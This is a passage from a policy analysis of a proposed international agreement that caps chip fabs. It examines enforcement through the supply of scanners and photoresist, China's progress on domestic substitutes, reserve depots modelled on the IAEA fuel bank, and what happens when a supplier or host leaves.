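| Etching and deposition tools | More than 40 per cent of Chinese fabs' purchases in 2025 | – |
| Immersion scanners | About five a year | Trials in fabs |
| EUV scanners | None | A light source, but no chips |
| Immersion photoresist | Under 1 per cent of supply | Some progress, according to chipmakers |
| EUV photoresist | None in volume | Early research |

Photoresist is a surprisingly large gap in China's domestic supply, given that it costs far less to develop than a scanner. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of immersion photoresist below 1 per cent. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, cites sources at Chinese chipmakers who see "significant progress" in the country's potential to make photoresist. The two accounts are compatible,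 because a company can produce promising samples long before a fab is willing to use its photoresist on production wafers. Japan could still stop a fab that had Chinese scanners but needed Japanese photoresist.

Forecasts of when China will catch up vary widely. UBS, a Swiss bank, expects high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* covers a harder goal, the large-scale commercial use of immersion scanners good enough for 7 nm chips. It puts that in the mid-2030s, and the same for EUV in the late 2030s.

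The forecasters matched China's 2025 immersion prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML and its customers then needed eight to eleven years to reach 7 nm, so at the same pace China would get there between 2033 and 2036. This is a sensible starting point, but it rests on the history of one company. China can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former engineers and take apart its machines. AI could also speed up design and simulation, which the forecasters' baseline leaves out. However, China's suppliers are less experienced than Zeiss was when work on EUV began, which could slow progress.

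Refusing to supply an EUV fab would probably still be effective in the early 2030s. It could lose its effect sooner for immersion fabs, especially if Chinese photoresist improves. Inspectors should count domestically made scanners towards a cap just as they count imported ones, although refusing supplies would no longer help enforce the limit on domestic scanners.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

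ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that tighter controls under the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, because China is a large market for it. But CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also concludes that export controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent push for self-sufficiency.

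Another CSIS study makes the opposing case. China set targets for home-made immersion and EUV scanners in 2015, three years before the United States began its modern use of chip export controls. Chinese toolmakers' research spending rose quickly both before and after the controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States had not restricted exports of those machines.

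The study accepts that controls made Chinese leaders and companies keener to replace foreign tools, but argues that the later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. This seems right, but the study's own account of YMTC is a warning for a fab agreement. In 2019, YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology because YMTC feared a significant American control, although none yet applied to it.

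Fear of losing foreign supply matters because new toolmakers need fabs willing to test their machines on real wafers. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese chipmakers have generally avoided home-made scanners because ASML's are faster and waste fewer chips. A chipmaker that expects to lose ASML's service has a reason to accept the worse machine and help improve it. Foreign chipmakers with plants in China may be hedging too. TrendForce's *U.S. Export Curbs Backfire?* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating Chinese etching tools as a backup for their plants there, although Samsung denied it.

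Reliable supplies would give fabs less reason to help China's programme succeed, but would not end it. The programme has state money and, since the end of 2025, a rule that Chinese companies adding fab capacity must buy at least half their equipment at home.

### Whether the host would give in

The claim that a host would return to the agreement is the weakest of the five. Refusing supplies can stop a fab but cannot force the host government to change its mind. Iran lived with severe sanctions for years, and SMIC has kept making 5 nm chips despite their high cost and low yield. A government that saw advanced AI as decisive for its security might accept the loss of a fab if it could first make several million chips.

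Refusing supplies is more promising against smaller breaches. An operator that wanted to exceed its cap by a tenth would risk the whole fab for a modest gain, and the host government would have little reason to defend it.

### How to protect a fab from arbitrary refusal

The same dependence would make hosts reluctant to join. Japan's controls on South Korea followed a dispute about wartime labour. The U.S. Department of Commerce restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua partly because of the threat that new production posed to the economic viability of American suppliers. More than five years later, in 2024, an American judge acquitted the company of stealing trade secrets. Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies depend heavily on chips, would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that exposed their fabs to export controls like these.

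Suppliers could promise to provide whatever a fab needs to run within its cap. Japan eventually did something similar for Korean buyers of photoresist, with bulk licences that covered three years' supply, according to AnandTech's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*. A fab agreement could also use three-year licences, with quantities that the secretariat adjusts each year, and let suppliers end them only after a finding of breach. A government could still break its promise. Other members could make it pay for the lost output, about $11 million a day for the illustrative fab, but they could not supply a Dutch engineer or a Zeiss mirror themselves.

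Giving written reasons for every refusal would take little effort and might expose a commercial motive, but the main benefit is that it would allow an appeal. An appeal is useful only if the fab is still running when it ends. In 2019, a Japanese review could last longer than a Korean firm's stock, so a fab could have won its case after it had already stopped production. Supplies within the cap should therefore continue until the appeals panel has ruled. This would let a cheating operator receive photoresist for a few more weeks, which seems acceptable.

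A reserve of photoresist and parts protects the fab even if a supplier ignores the panel, but it also protects a host that is about to break the agreement.

| Photoresist reserve | Wafers after a cut-off | Working AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 20,000 | 0.84 million |
| Three months | 60,000 | 2.5 million |
| Six months | 120,000 | 5.0 million |
| Twelve months | 240,000 | 10.1 million |

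If the secretariat has 50 days to decide a case and the appeals panel has 30, a dispute could last almost three months. A three-month reserve of supplies would cover that period, but it would also let the host make 2.5 million chips after leaving the agreement. Each extra month of reserve would add 840,000 chips. The host would also know in advance when it would leave, so it could fill the reserve first.

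Keeping most of the reserve abroad could ease this conflict. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose reactor fuel supply fails for reasons outside their control. The agency can sell them fuel only if they meet its safeguards conditions. A fab could similarly keep one month's supply of photoresist on site and two months' supply in a depot in another country with no large chip industry. The depot would supply the fab if a supplier cut it off unfairly, but would close if the fab's host country expelled the inspectors.

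A photoresist depot would be harder to run than a uranium bank. Photoresist expires, so the depot would have to send its oldest bottles to the fab every few months and replace them. Each fab also uses its own recipes. The host would have to trust the depot's country, which suppliers might pressure. Even so, a depot would protect a law-abiding fab almost as well as a full on-site reserve would, while leaving a defecting fab with a third as much photoresist.

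### If a supplier leaves

A supplier might leave because it wants to withhold goods or because it wants to sell them freely. If the Netherlands left and stopped servicing scanners, the approval body could still approve repairs, but ASML would not carry them out. The fabs' hosts would then ask why they should keep to a cap without getting what they were promised in return. Security Council approval similarly did not guarantee that Iran would receive goods after the United States left the deal and threatened exporters with sanctions.

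A supplier that left the agreement to sell freely would be more dangerous. If Japan sold photoresist without approval, inspectors could still compare a capped fab's output with its limit, but other members could no longer punish a breach by withholding photoresist.

A long notice period would help in both cases. If a departing supplier had to honour existing approvals for a year, hosts would have time to find other sources and the remaining members could renegotiate. A year is too short to replace the only maker of a good, so the agreement should specify what happens to the caps if supply stops. Releasing every host from its cap at once would let one supplier destroy the agreement. Keeping the caps while a supplier cut off the fabs would be unfair, and hosts would probably ignore them. A compromise would be to let an affected fab buy substitute parts without prior approval, as long as it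 reported them and stayed within its cap.

### If a host leaves

A host that leaves the agreement keeps its scanners, as Iran kept its centrifuges and the knowledge of how to build them. But unlike in Iran's case, the fab's output should fall as its stocks run out, unless the host has found other supplies by then.

Members would have to stop sales to the whole country, because an uncapped fab could pass its photoresist to the capped one. That would also harm makers of car and phone chips. The host could retaliate by restricting other exports that members need, even if members control the chip supplies. In 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and foreign manufacturers soon reported shortages.

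Automatic suspension would deter a host from leaving, because the host could not divide the other members or prolong the talks while it stockpiled supplies. A negotiated response would allow for honest mistakes and for a new government that wanted to return, but it would also give a determined host time to turn its stocks into chips.

Snapback was meant to make a response automatic. It allowed sanctions to return without a vote to restore them, but states could still dispute whether the conditions for restoring them had been met. They did so in both 2020 and 2025, and no further step could make China and Russia accept the 2025 result.

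Snapback was also slow. The Europeans triggered it more than four years after Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments, perhaps because they hoped the threat would be more useful than the sanctions. Even when a rule's consequences are automatic, they can't begin until a government triggers them.

Snapback needed the cooperation of every state that might trade with Iran. A suspension of EUV supplies would be easier to enforce because only a few states would need to cooperate. If China disputed the suspension, Dutch and Japanese companies would still not deliver. But the Dutch government might hesitate to suspend supplies, because ASML would lose a large customer.

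The suspension should therefore depend on events that inspectors can confirm, so that no government has to make an accusation. If photoresist is delivered monthly and the host expels the inspectors, the ordinary rules would block the next delivery, because nobody could verify how the fab used the last one. The supply of new scanners and upgrades should stop on the same day. With a month's reserve on site and part of the last delivery unused, the fab would run out within about two months.

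A disputed breach should be handled more slowly. If the secretariat suspects that a fab has exceeded its cap by a tenth and the operator blames a change of product, members should freeze upgrades but allow photoresist and repairs to continue while the appeals panel examines the records. If the panel finds a breach, supplies should stop after 30 days unless the operator has removed the extra capacity or a majority of the other members votes to allow more time. Supplies should resume without another vote once inspectors have counted the scanners and checked the stores.
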